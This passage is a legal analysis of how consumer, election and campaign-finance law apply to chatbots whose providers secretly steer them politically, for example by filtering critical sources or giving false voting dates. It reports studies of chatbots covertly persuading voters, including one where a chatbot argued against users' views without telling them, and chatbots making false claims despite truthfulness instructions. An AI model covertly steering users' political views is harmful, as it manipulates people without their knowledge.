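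The accusation of inconsistency is fair when it concerns a single sentence. A provider cannot claim a speaker's right to call the critic a fraudster and also say that it expressed nothing and only supplied the software. If management wrote the sentence about the critic, the claim that the provider expressed nothing is false.

The idea that a provider must be either a publisher or a manufacturer is less convincing as a rule about whole companies. A newspaper is the speaker of its editorials, but it would be treated as an ordinary manufacturer if its ink poisoned people. Similarly, a chatbot company can be the publisher of answers it dictates and the manufacturer of an app that lacks age checks.

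US procedure also allows inconsistent defences, so a company doesn't have to choose between them early. Under a doctrine called judicial estoppel, a court can stop a party from contradicting a position it took in an earlier case, but usually only if the earlier court accepted that position. The Colorado court has not ruled on xAI's arguments, so xAI could probably still call Grok a tool in another case, though doing so would somewhat damage its credibility.

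Claimants may also describe the same answer in two ways, as the company's statement in a defamation claim and as the output of a faulty machine in a product claim. That is legitimate while the facts are unclear, because a claimant who has not seen the system prompt cannot know whether someone planted the accusation or the model hallucinated it. Once discovery shows which happened, the judge can dismiss the claim that does not fit the facts.

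## Deceiving consumers about what the chatbot is

Consumer law might give users a claim against a provider whose chatbot secretly favours one candidate, which neither defamation law nor product liability does. It covers companies that misdescribe their products. If a provider advertises its chatbot as neutral but instructs it to prefer a candidate, the advertisement is false, and nobody has to find a false statement in the chatbot's answers.

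### What counts as deceptive or unfair

The main American rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy statement from 1983, the FTC has to establish three things to prove deception:

- a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers;
- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
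- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

The FTC does not need to find a particular consumer who believed the claim, as the media advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out. It also does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Whether a claim is express or implied affects what the FTC must prove. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, explains that the FTC presumes express claims to be material. When an implied claim is not reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers understand it that way. Sayyed ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to January 2021.

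Unfairness is a separate test that doesn't require a misleading statement. The practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A claim over a hidden political preference would probably fail for lack of substantial injury. The FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness generally excludes emotional and other subjective harm, and Sayyed thinks that receiving politically unwelcome answers is closer to that kind of harm. The rest of the test would be easier to meet, since users can't avoid a preference they don't know about and gain nothing from its secrecy. Losing a vote because of a false election date is a more serious harm, but unfairness cases mostly concern money, health and safety.

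### A chatbot advertised as neutral

Suppose a provider states on its website, "Our assistant is politically neutral", but uses the system prompt to make the chatbot speak better of one candidate. The claim is express and false. A reasonable user would take it to mean at least that the company has not instructed the chatbot to take sides. The FTC would presume that the claim is material, and the provider would have trouble rebutting that because it probably advertised neutrality to attract users who care about it. This would be a good deception case even if every fact in the chatbot's answers were correct.

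Most real advertising is vaguer. xAI has marketed Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", and Anthropic has described Claude as trained "to be safe, accurate, and secure". A company can sincerely believe that it seeks the truth and still have strong political opinions, so a slant alone does not disprove xAI's slogan. An instruction to ignore sources critical of the owner is harder to reconcile with the slogan, because users who ask a truth-seeking chatbot to name people who spread misinformation would not expect the company to have ruled out its owner as an answer.

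Gab's open advertising of Arya as conservative protects it against a claim over conservative answers, though not if the chatbot denies the Holocaust.

A provider that makes no claim about neutrality is in a much safer position. In a 1984 case about tractors that could spray burning fuel at their drivers, the FTC decided that it should usually judge pure silence as possible unfairness, not deception. But a half-truth can still be deceptive. If a provider claims that its chatbot "searches the whole web" but filters out critics of its owner, the claim makes the omission misleading.

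A company's good faith is no defence to a deception claim, even if an employee acting alone inserted the content. The FTC would be unlikely to pursue a slant that lasted a few hours, but it might look at what the company promised afterwards. If a company promised stricter checks on prompt changes, as xAI did in May 2025, and didn't carry them out, the FTC could compare the promise with the change log and wouldn't need to judge the chatbot's political answers.

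### When somebody pays for the answer

Undisclosed advertising is the closest established analogy. If an insurer pays a provider to have its chatbot recommend the insurer's policies, and users think the advice is independent, the provider is deceiving them even if the policies are good. The FTC told search engines in 2002 that they should clearly distinguish paid results from ordinary ones. It repeated this in 2013 and issued a general statement on disguised advertisements in 2015.

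The FTC's 2020 case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans, most closely resembles the undisclosed preference. LendEDU called its rankings "objective" and "unbiased", but the FTC alleged that it sold lenders higher positions. The company agreed to pay $350,000. The FTC could check the word "objective" against the payments without working out how the lenders should have been ranked.

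The FTC has also challenged a commercial version of the source filter. In 2022 the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million after the agency accused it of withholding customer reviews with fewer than four stars. The reviews it published may all have been genuine, but together they gave a false picture. A chatbot that claims to summarize what drivers think but ignores bad reviews of its owner's cars would be open to the same accusation.

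In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence those answers. A secret instruction to favour an advertiser would break that specific promise.

The analogy between paid recommendations and political preferences is imperfect. A company can disclose payment with the single word "Sponsored", whose meaning hardly anyone disputes. Readers also tend to expect opinions from the media, but not paid recommendations. It is therefore less obvious that consumers need to know about an owner's unpaid political preference. But if the owner has such a preference and the provider has denied it, the provider has made the same kind of false claim as LendEDU.

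### Puffery, measurement and political truth

Companies may legally exaggerate in ways that no sensible customer takes literally, which lawyers call puffery. A federal appeals court decided in 2000 that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when used on its own. Sayyed also considers "truth-seeking AI companion" puffery, along with "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket".

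Prager University, a conservative media organization, sued Google for false advertising after YouTube restricted some of its videos despite the platform's professed commitment to free expression. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2020 that YouTube's statements were too vague to be false. xAI could rely on that decision to defend its "truth-seeking" slogan, and would probably win if the FTC's case rested on the slogan alone. The defence is weaker for "politically neutral", and it shouldn't work at all for "we do not instruct our chatbot to favour any party", because that is a factual statement about the company's own conduct.

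Another objection is that nobody can measure slant because there is no neutral chatbot to compare with. Every finished chatbot reflects its developer's choices in fine-tuning. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) argues that a single fact in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but that it makes no sense to call a language model's overall behaviour accurate or inaccurate, just as it makes no sense for a search engine's algorithm.

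These difficulties are a serious obstacle to a case based only on a chatbot's average score on a political quiz, but they matter much less when a written instruction exists. Investigators who have a prompt containing the instruction "speak better of candidate A" do not need to define perfect neutrality. They could also ask the chatbot the same questions about both candidates, with and without the instruction, to see what it changes.

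A slant that comes from fine-tuning is harder to prove, and a company might defend itself with a good score on an industry test of even-handedness. But the FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. A company that knows it trained its chatbot to favour a candidate has no reasonable basis for calling it neutral, even if it scored well on the test.

The most serious objection is that regulators could use consumer protection power for political ends. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories imagine an agency announcing that newspapers have implicitly promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. Few Americans would call that consumer protection. A future FTC with different politics could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on vaccines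 or climate science.

The FTC took this view in 2004, when the advocacy groups MoveOn.org and Common Cause asked it to act against Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". FTC chairman Timothy Muris refused because the agency would have had to evaluate the content of the news, which he called "a task the First Amendment leaves to the American people".

Sayyed's proposal would answer much of this concern by limiting the FTC to claims it can verify, such as that a chatbot followed a stated constraint, consulted particular sources or avoided specified data. The FTC would not challenge the viewpoint of advice or opinions. It could find the claim "we give no instructions about candidates" false without deciding which candidate deserves praise, and the company could keep its slant if it dropped the claim. A court might still treat the word "neutral" on its own like "Fair and Balanced", so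 the FTC's case would depend heavily on how specific the advertising was.

### The FTC's draft policy on altered answers

The FTC has proposed going much further. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The order gave the FTC's chairman until March 11, 2026, to explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*. The agency missed that deadline and published a draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on July 1 after a 2–0 vote. It took comments until July 31 and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

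The draft's reasoning, as summarized in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), runs as follows.

1. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems try to achieve what users ask for and expect, within technical limits.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect answers that no undisclosed ideological objective has distorted.
3. A company that steers its system toward such an objective may be deceiving them.
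4. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the objective, but the disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users actually expect.

This theory does not cover ordinary hallucinations, although a company can still get into legal trouble for misrepresenting how often they occur. The draft addresses deliberate steering, which makes it one of the few American consumer law documents in which intent matters. The company's reason for steering does not matter, so a provider that slants answers to comply with a state law is in the same position as one that does it to please its owner.

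The weak point is the first step, where the draft derives one promise for the whole industry from different companies' slogans. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories say the draft cites no survey of what consumers understand and no complaint data. The draft does cite a figure that users accept more than 90% of answers without checking them, but Sayyed replies that this shows that people rely on chatbots, not what they believe about how companies train them. The draft also concedes that users expect a system to balance accuracy against other aims. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes the draft as listing "succinctness, clarity, relevance" among these aims. The FTC would then have to say which undisclosed aims are deceptive, and a footnote in the draft acknowledges that this line may be difficult to draw.

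The draft's examples are also one-sided. It warns about developers who pursue "equity" or try to correct "historical injustices", but exempts certain safety refusals and cybersecurity limits. Sayyed objects that undisclosed safety rules also steer users away from what they wanted. Grok's instruction in February 2025 to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would be an excellent example by the draft's logic, because xAI admitted to it, so nobody has to infer it from a developer's remarks. An agency that acted against only one political side's slant would have great difficulty under the First Amendment. The federal procurement order of July 2025 is similarly one-sided but easier to defend.

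The draft contends that Colorado's AI act could conflict with Section 5 by pushing companies to alter their answers. This argument is weak because a company can follow Colorado's law and avoid deceiving users by telling them that it does. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) finds that the draft is aggressive on deception but offers no meaningful argument for overriding state law. In any case, a policy statement could not bind companies or cancel state laws. The FTC would only be telling companies which cases it thinks it can bring.

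The FTC also has no precedents to cite. The technology policy think tank TechFreedom (2026) found that none of the agency's consumer cases involving AI appeared to have led to a decision on the merits. The cases concerned express claims about performance, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

### What authorities have investigated so far

Missouri's inquiry is almost entirely about political slant. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then the state's attorney general, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Someone had asked their chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism", and three had put Trump last. In the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, Bailey cites the state's consumer protection law and asks whether the companies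 trained their chatbots to distort history while advertising them as neutral. In the letters, he demands internal records on how the companies select or censor inputs.

The question about advertising is legitimate, but the evidence is poor. The ranking is an opinion, outsiders cannot tell from it whether anyone at the companies wanted Trump ranked last, and Bailey treats the correct answer as obvious in his announcement. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* calls the letters a pressure campaign. The letters come close to what critics of the FTC's draft fear, because the state objected to an answer about a politician and then looked for a deceptive claim.

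Florida's suit against OpenAI is much more substantial and is about other things. The attorney general sued OpenAI's companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's record. It cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and a study by broadcasters in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news had errors. It alleges that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

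The attorney general's summary of the suit lists dangers to children, addiction, data collection and concealed safety warnings, but not political slant. The complaint quotes ChatGPT telling a user that school shootings are a tool of the "deep state", but only as evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable. On September 28 the state asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). If the court accepts that slogans about expertise can deceive people, a claimant could cite the ruling to challenge slogans about neutrality.

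The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The reported subjects do not include political slant. As far as the public knows, the agency has begun with a more conventional question about safety, although it had proposed treating hidden ideology as deception.

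### European law and the DeepSeek case

The EU's counterpart to Section 5 is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A company commits a misleading action if it gives false information, or presents correct information deceptively, about matters such as its product's main characteristics. It commits a misleading omission if it hides material information that the average consumer needs. In both cases, the practice must also be likely to make consumers take a *transactional decision* they would not otherwise have taken.

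Subscribing to a chatbot is a transactional decision under the Directive. The European Commission's guidance also counts decisions such as continuing to use an online service, so a free chatbot is not automatically exempt. Italy's competition authority fined Facebook in 2018 for telling people its service was free without properly explaining that it made money from their data. A vote is not a transactional decision, so the Directive does not cover a slanted chatbot's effect on an election.

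Under these rules, falsely claiming that a chatbot is neutral when it has an undisclosed political preference would be a misleading action. A provider that said nothing about the preference could face a claim of misleading omission, but a court would have to accept that the average consumer needs to know about a chatbot's political instructions before choosing it. That seems reasonable for a chatbot sold as a news or reference service, but less so for one that writes computer code.

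The company's intentions matter as little as they do in the United States. An Austrian travel agency advertised hotels as exclusive to it after the hotels had guaranteed this by contract. The hotels broke the guarantee, and in 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that the advertisement could be misleading even though the agency had been careful. A provider's claim that its chatbot is neutral could likewise be misleading even if the provider didn't know it had built the chatbot on a slanted model.

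The Directive allows ordinary advertising exaggeration, but authorities can require a company to prove its factual claims. It also bans some practices regardless of their effect on consumers, including paid promotion disguised as editorial content and search results that conceal payments for a higher position. It has no such ban on unpaid political slant. Duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system come from the AI Act.

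The first prominent European consumer case over a chatbot's false answers concerned DeepSeek. In June 2025 the Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into whether the company had warned users clearly enough about hallucinations. DeepSeek offered to make its warnings more visible and easier to understand, to provide them in Italian and to work on reducing hallucinations. The authority accepted these commitments and announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case without imposing a fine or finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. The company risks a fine of up to €10 million if it breaks its commitments.

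The investigation did not cover political slant, even though DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan are among the best documented examples of a political line in a chatbot. The new warnings don't cover it either, because they concern accidental errors. The case does establish that an authority can treat a chatbot company's failure to inform users about false answers as a consumer law matter, and a complaint about undisclosed political training could build on this.

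### Who can sue, and what the terms of service can exclude

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. It can order a company to stop making a claim, but it usually cannot fine it for a first violation. A company that breaks the resulting order risks a fine of more than $50,000 per violation. In 2021, the Supreme Court took away the agency's easiest route to refunds for consumers. The main remaining route requires the FTC to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A written order to slant a chatbot that the company calls neutral would be very good evidence of that. Deliberate insertion therefore matters little to whether the company broke the law, but it greatly improves customers' chances of getting money back.

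State attorneys general can often seek penalties immediately. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Most states also let consumers sue, but many require them to have lost money or property. A subscriber who paid for a neutral chatbot could claim part of the price, but a free user may have nothing to recover. A competitor that lost business because of the false claim of neutrality can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal false advertising law, and may have more reason to sue than any individual user.

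In the EU, national authorities enforce the Directive, and consumer organizations can bring collective actions. Since 2022, individual consumers must also have access to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or ending the contract. When authorities coordinate action against infringements in several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries.

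Providers will point to their terms of service. A company can legitimately use these to disclaim any guarantee of accurate answers, which helps against a customer who complains about an ordinary hallucination. In the United States, terms that require private arbitration and exclude class actions can also make it impractical for users to sue over a small subscription fee. But the terms do not bind the FTC or a state attorney general, because neither agreed to them.

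A provider cannot cure a false advertisement by contradicting it in its terms of service. The FTC has long held that fine print does not correct a prominent false claim, and Sayyed, who criticizes most of the agency's draft, agrees on this point. California law also voids contract terms that excuse a company from responsibility for its own fraud. A statement on page nine of the terms that answers "may reflect the company's values" would therefore give little protection to a provider whose home page promises neutrality.

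A company could normally defeat a deception claim by stating clearly next to the chat window that it has told the chatbot to favour one party. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories suggest a less confrontational form of disclosure, in which companies publish their system prompts. Because the prompts already exist, companies would not have to describe their own views in words chosen by the government. In a 2026 study the signatories cite, 89% of participants supported at least some transparency of this kind. Publishing the prompts would reveal the instruction behind the undisclosed preference and the source filter, but not a slant that the developer had trained into the model.

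## Election law and chatbots steered for or against a candidate

Consumer law covers a hidden political preference only if the provider has misdescribed its chatbot. Election law could apply to the preference itself, whatever the provider advertised. But legislators wrote election law for donations, campaign advertisements and underhanded tactics against voters, and much of it fits badly when a chatbot simply describes one candidate more favorably.

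### How far a steered chatbot can move voters

Chatbots can change people's minds about a candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this before the 2024 US presidential election in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). About 2,300 Americans talked briefly with a chatbot instructed to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved roughly 10 points toward that candidate. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

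The chatbots made inaccurate claims despite instructions to be truthful, according to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025). A provider that tells a chatbot to favor a candidate "without a single false fact" may therefore still get false claims.

Effects on policy views can also last. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on immigration with 5,198 people. Compared with a placebo, a conversation with a chatbot that argued for immigration moved attitudes by 0.363 scale points immediately, and the effect was still 0.206 points five weeks later.

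In these studies the researchers made sure that a political conversation took place, and Lin's participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. A hidden instruction in an everyday assistant operates under less favorable conditions for persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested such an instruction on 3,160 registered voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. That group's attitudes shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

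In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points. The main difficulty for the hidden campaign was finding a chance to raise the subject. Four in ten people in that group never encountered it, although the researchers had added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Users in the hidden group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

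The experiment concerned a policy few people feel strongly about, and the researchers expect even smaller effects in a prominent election. But when a user asks about the candidates, a chatbot that favours one doesn't need to find a way to raise the subject. Such questions are rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A secret preference would probably change few votes, though a few can decide a close race. American campaign finance and voter deception laws generally don't require proof that anyone voted differently, so the findings are more relevant to whether new laws are needed than to liability under existing ones.

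### When favouring a candidate counts as campaign spending

US law prohibits corporations from giving federal candidates money or "anything of value" to influence an election. Free goods and services count as in-kind contributions. But since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, a corporation may spend as much as it likes on its own political messages if it acts independently of the candidates.

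If the company coordinates its message with a campaign, the spending becomes a contribution again. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these rules, uses a three-part test, as described in the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021):

- someone other than the campaign pays for the message;
- the message meets one of five content standards;
- the payer and the campaign have dealt with each other over the message in one of five ways, for example because the campaign asked for it.

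A provider could slant its chatbot's answers at a campaign's request and still fall outside the second part, because it pays nobody to display answers in its own chatbot. The content standards cover broadcasts and "public communications", and an online message is a public communication only if somebody pays to place it on another person's website. In 2022 the FEC extended this to apps and advertising platforms but kept the fee requirement.

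That exception does not cover every cost connected to unpaid online posts. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the FEC had applied it too broadly to a group that openly coordinated with Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and treated most of its costs, including staff, as costs of such posts. On that reasoning, the money a provider spends on testing and fine-tuning a chatbot for a campaign could be an illegal contribution even if the answers themselves are exempt. The FEC could also treat the slant as a free service to the campaign.

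In the test case of the undisclosed preference, management prefers one candidate and no campaign is involved. An American company is entitled to act on that preference, but it must disclose independent expenditures, meaning spending on messages that expressly advocate a candidate's election or defeat. A chatbot that tells users to vote for candidate A probably meets that definition, while one that only describes A more warmly probably doesn't.

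Even a chatbot answer that includes "vote for A" may not trigger a report, because the duty to report starts when the company has spent more than $250 in a year. Campaign finance law measures influence by the money spent on it, and an employee can add a sentence to a system prompt in a few minutes at almost no cost.

Federal law bars foreign nationals, including foreign companies, from making independent expenditures, so a Chinese provider that instructed its chatbot to urge Americans to vote for a candidate would have a much weaker legal defense than xAI or OpenAI.

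### Twitter's blocked story and Gmail's spam filter

The nearest precedents are two FEC decisions on complaints that technology companies had illegally helped Joe Biden's campaign in 2020. That October, the *New York Post* published emails said to come from a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter. Twitter blocked users from sharing links to the articles. It also labeled some of Trump's tweets about election fraud as disputed. The Republican National Committee complained that the blocking was an illegal corporate contribution to Biden's campaign, and another complaint alleged the same about the labels.

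The FEC unanimously found no reason to believe the allegation. Twitter had existing policies against hacked material and private information, federal agencies had warned it of a possible leak involving Hunter Biden, and the articles showed private email addresses and phone numbers. The commission accepted that Twitter had acted to protect its brand and advertising income. It added that Twitter had placed the labels on its own website and that nothing suggested contact with the campaign.

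The Gmail complaint relied on statistics from researchers at North Carolina State University, who had signed up 102 email accounts to candidates' mailing lists. In accounts that nobody touched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican campaign emails as spam but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Microsoft's Outlook marked a larger share of Democratic emails as spam. When the researchers moved every message out of Gmail's spam folder, its rates fell to about 5% for Republican emails and zero for Democratic ones, so the filter was learning from users' actions.

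Google did not explain the gap in detail. The FEC still dismissed the complaint, reasoning in its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) that a benefit to one party is not a contribution if the company's purpose is commercial. The researchers had written that they saw no reason to suspect a deliberate attempt to influence voters.

Both decisions depended on purpose, so they protect a provider whose chatbot leans toward one party because of its training data. They would help a provider much less if its management had written "speak better of candidate A", because the complainants in both cases lacked that kind of evidence. Lopsided answers, like the voting recommendations that GPT and Grok gave in October 2026, resemble the Gmail study as evidence.

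The provider might reply that the slant is good for business. In *Supplemental Statement of Reasons*, Dickerson and Trainor, two of the commissioners in the Twitter case, wrote that a commercial product doesn't have to be politically neutral. They cited an app that the FEC had allowed to feature only Democratic candidates, because its makers expected this to attract users. Gab could make a similar argument about Arya, but a provider that hides its preference can't, because a slant that users don't know about won't attract them. Dickerson and Trainor also excluded decisions made "for the purpose of encouraging Americans to vote one way or another", which describes the instruction fairly well.

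### The press exemption

Even a provider that admitted it wanted candidate A to win could avoid liability under campaign finance law by arguing that its chatbot is part of the press. The law exempts the cost of news stories, commentary and editorials, so a newspaper can endorse a candidate without reporting the cost of the page. The exemption covers websites and other electronic publications, but not outlets that a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls. The outlet must also be performing a "legitimate press function". To decide whether it is, the FEC considers whether the material is available to the general public and comparable in form to what the outlet normally issues.

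Cooksey, a third commissioner in the Twitter case, wrote in *Statement of Reasons* that he would have dismissed the complaints solely because Twitter is a publisher and publishers may favour a candidate. He was not convinced that Twitter had been neutral but thought this made no difference. Dickerson and Trainor agreed, but the FEC needs four votes to act, so the view of these three commissioners is not its official position.

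In one respect, a chatbot provider has a better claim to the exemption than Twitter, which mostly carried other people's posts. If management decides what the chatbot should say about a candidate, the answer is the company's own commentary. Cooksey also cites an earlier FEC opinion that applied the exemption to an app with algorithmically selected news. Anyone can question a public chatbot, and its slanted answers look like its other answers.

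However, a general assistant used mostly for emails and code is not obviously in the business of news or commentary. An editorial is also public, so the other candidate can read it and respond, whereas a chatbot's answer goes to a single user. The exemption fits a chatbot sold as a news service reasonably well. A court should be more sceptical of applying it to a general assistant presented as having no opinions, although the First Amendment would still protect most of that assistant's output about candidates.

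A company can fall outside the press exemption if a candidate owns it. Trump owned most of Truth Social's parent company when he ran for president in 2024. Truth Search AI came out the following year, but the exemption probably would not have covered it if it had existed during the campaign. A press company can also lose the exemption by doing a campaign's work. In 2016 the publisher of the *National Enquirer* bought a former model's story about an affair with Trump for $150,000 to keep it out of the news, having agreed to help his campaign with such stories. The FEC did not accept that this was a press function, and the company paid a $187,500 penalty in 2021. A provider that filtered out damaging articles at a campaign's request would be doing something similar and might lose the exemption too.

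The exemption has the same drawback as a free speech defence, because a provider that presents its chatbot as a publication makes itself easier to sue for defamation.

These questions have limited practical effect for now because the FEC lost its quorum in the spring of 2025 and has since been unable to approve enforcement actions or issue advisory opinions. By December 2026 it had more than 300 pending enforcement matters, about a third of them approaching the five-year limit for civil penalties, according to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. The Senate was expected to vote on December 7 on two nominees whose confirmation would restore the quorum. The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, but only for knowing and wilful violations, as Garrett (2025) of the Congressional Research Service notes. A rival candidate normally has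 to complain to the FEC first and can sue the provider directly only if the FEC defies a court order to act.

### A false voting date

Lies about when or how to vote can stop people from voting. The Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages "intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". A law against telling voters the wrong election date is therefore much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a law against false political claims.

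No federal statute specifically prohibits giving voters a false date, and bills to create one have failed repeatedly since the mid-2000s. Prosecutors have instead used an 1870 law against conspiracies to deprive people of their rights. In November 2016 Douglass Mackey, a far-right influencer, posted images telling Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. People texted the number shown from at least 4,900 phone numbers. A jury convicted Mackey in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

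In July 2025 the federal appeals court in New York reversed Mackey's conviction and ordered an acquittal. Members of private Twitter groups had discussed spreading such images, but prosecutors had not proved that Mackey agreed with any of them to do it. The court did not decide whether the 1870 law covers lies about voting or whether the First Amendment protects them. A trial judge had earlier let the case proceed on both points, so prosecutors can still use the theory, but no appeals court has approved it.

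A chatbot company might be easier to convict than Mackey. If a manager orders the false date and an engineer who knows the purpose writes it into the prompt, their messages may provide the evidence of an agreement that was missing in Mackey's case. Some courts hold in civil suits that employees of one company cannot conspire with each other, but courts generally don't apply that rule in criminal cases. An employee who acted alone could not be convicted of conspiracy, because it requires at least two people.

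The Voting Rights Act is less helpful because it forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, and a calm chatbot answer that gives the wrong voting date contains no threat. In 2023 a federal judge applied the Act to automated calls, but those calls warned that voters who used postal ballots could end up in police and debt collectors' databases.

Some state laws almost perfectly fit the case where management deliberately has a chatbot give voters the wrong election date. Virginia makes it a crime to give registered voters information one knows to be false in order to impede their voting, and its law expressly mentions the date of the election. Minnesota has a similar ban for the 60 days before an election. It covers information transmitted "by any means", and the attorney general and injured voters can sue. Both laws require knowledge that the information is false and intent to hinder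 voting, and management has both in this case. The pattern of answers would also be good evidence, because a chatbot that gives the false date only to users who have expressed support for one party can hardly be making a random mistake.

Juries may still acquit a defendant who admits arranging a deceptive message. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer sent thousands of voters a robocall in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Kramer admitted arranging it but argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party did not recognize it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million under its rules on telephone calls, which don't cover a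 chatbot's written answers.

### Wrong answers that nobody is known to have ordered

Chatbots have often given false information about elections with no sign that their providers ordered it. After Biden withdrew from the presidential race on July 21, 2024, Grok wrongly told users that the deadline for putting a new candidate on the ballot had passed in nine states. The claim suggested that Harris could not replace Biden there, though it did not concern when to vote. Grok repeated it for about ten days. Five secretaries of state, who run their states' elections, then wrote to Musk, and X began directing users with election questions to the government site Vote.gov.

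Newer chatbots still make such errors. In November 2026 NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers.

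Nothing suggests that any of these companies wanted voters to get false information. Without that intent, the voter deception laws don't apply, even if many people miss the election. Complaints from officials can prove that a company knew of an error, as they can in a defamation case, but Virginia and Minnesota require intent as well as knowledge. A company that leaves a wrong date in place because its engineers are busy is probably safe from these laws. Prosecutors would have an argument if an internal message showed that a manager delayed the repair because the error was keeping the other party's voters at home. The laws cover communicating false information, not failing to correct it, but prosecutors could respond that the chatbot communicates the error again to every user who asks.

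### Laws against election deepfakes

More than two dozen US states have passed laws on deceptive AI-generated media in elections, but their definitions mostly exclude a steered chatbot's answers. A typical law covers images, audio or video that make a candidate appear to say or do something they did not. It would not cover a chatbot that writes a false claim about a candidate or reads one aloud in its usual voice, because the chatbot is not imitating anyone.

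California came closest to including chatbots. Its 2024 law on large platforms named "the output of chatbots" as an example of deceptive content, but it defined such content as audio or visual media. Florida's law covers "other digital content" made with generative AI, but only in political advertisements that seem to show a real person doing something they did not do.

Courts have also struck down some of these laws. The main California cases began with a parody advertisement in which an AI copy of Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". Musk shared it on X. California then passed two laws, one requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election media and the other prohibiting people from distributing it. Christopher Kohls, who made the video, and X both sued. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down the first law because it conflicted with Section 230 and the second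 because it violated the First Amendment.

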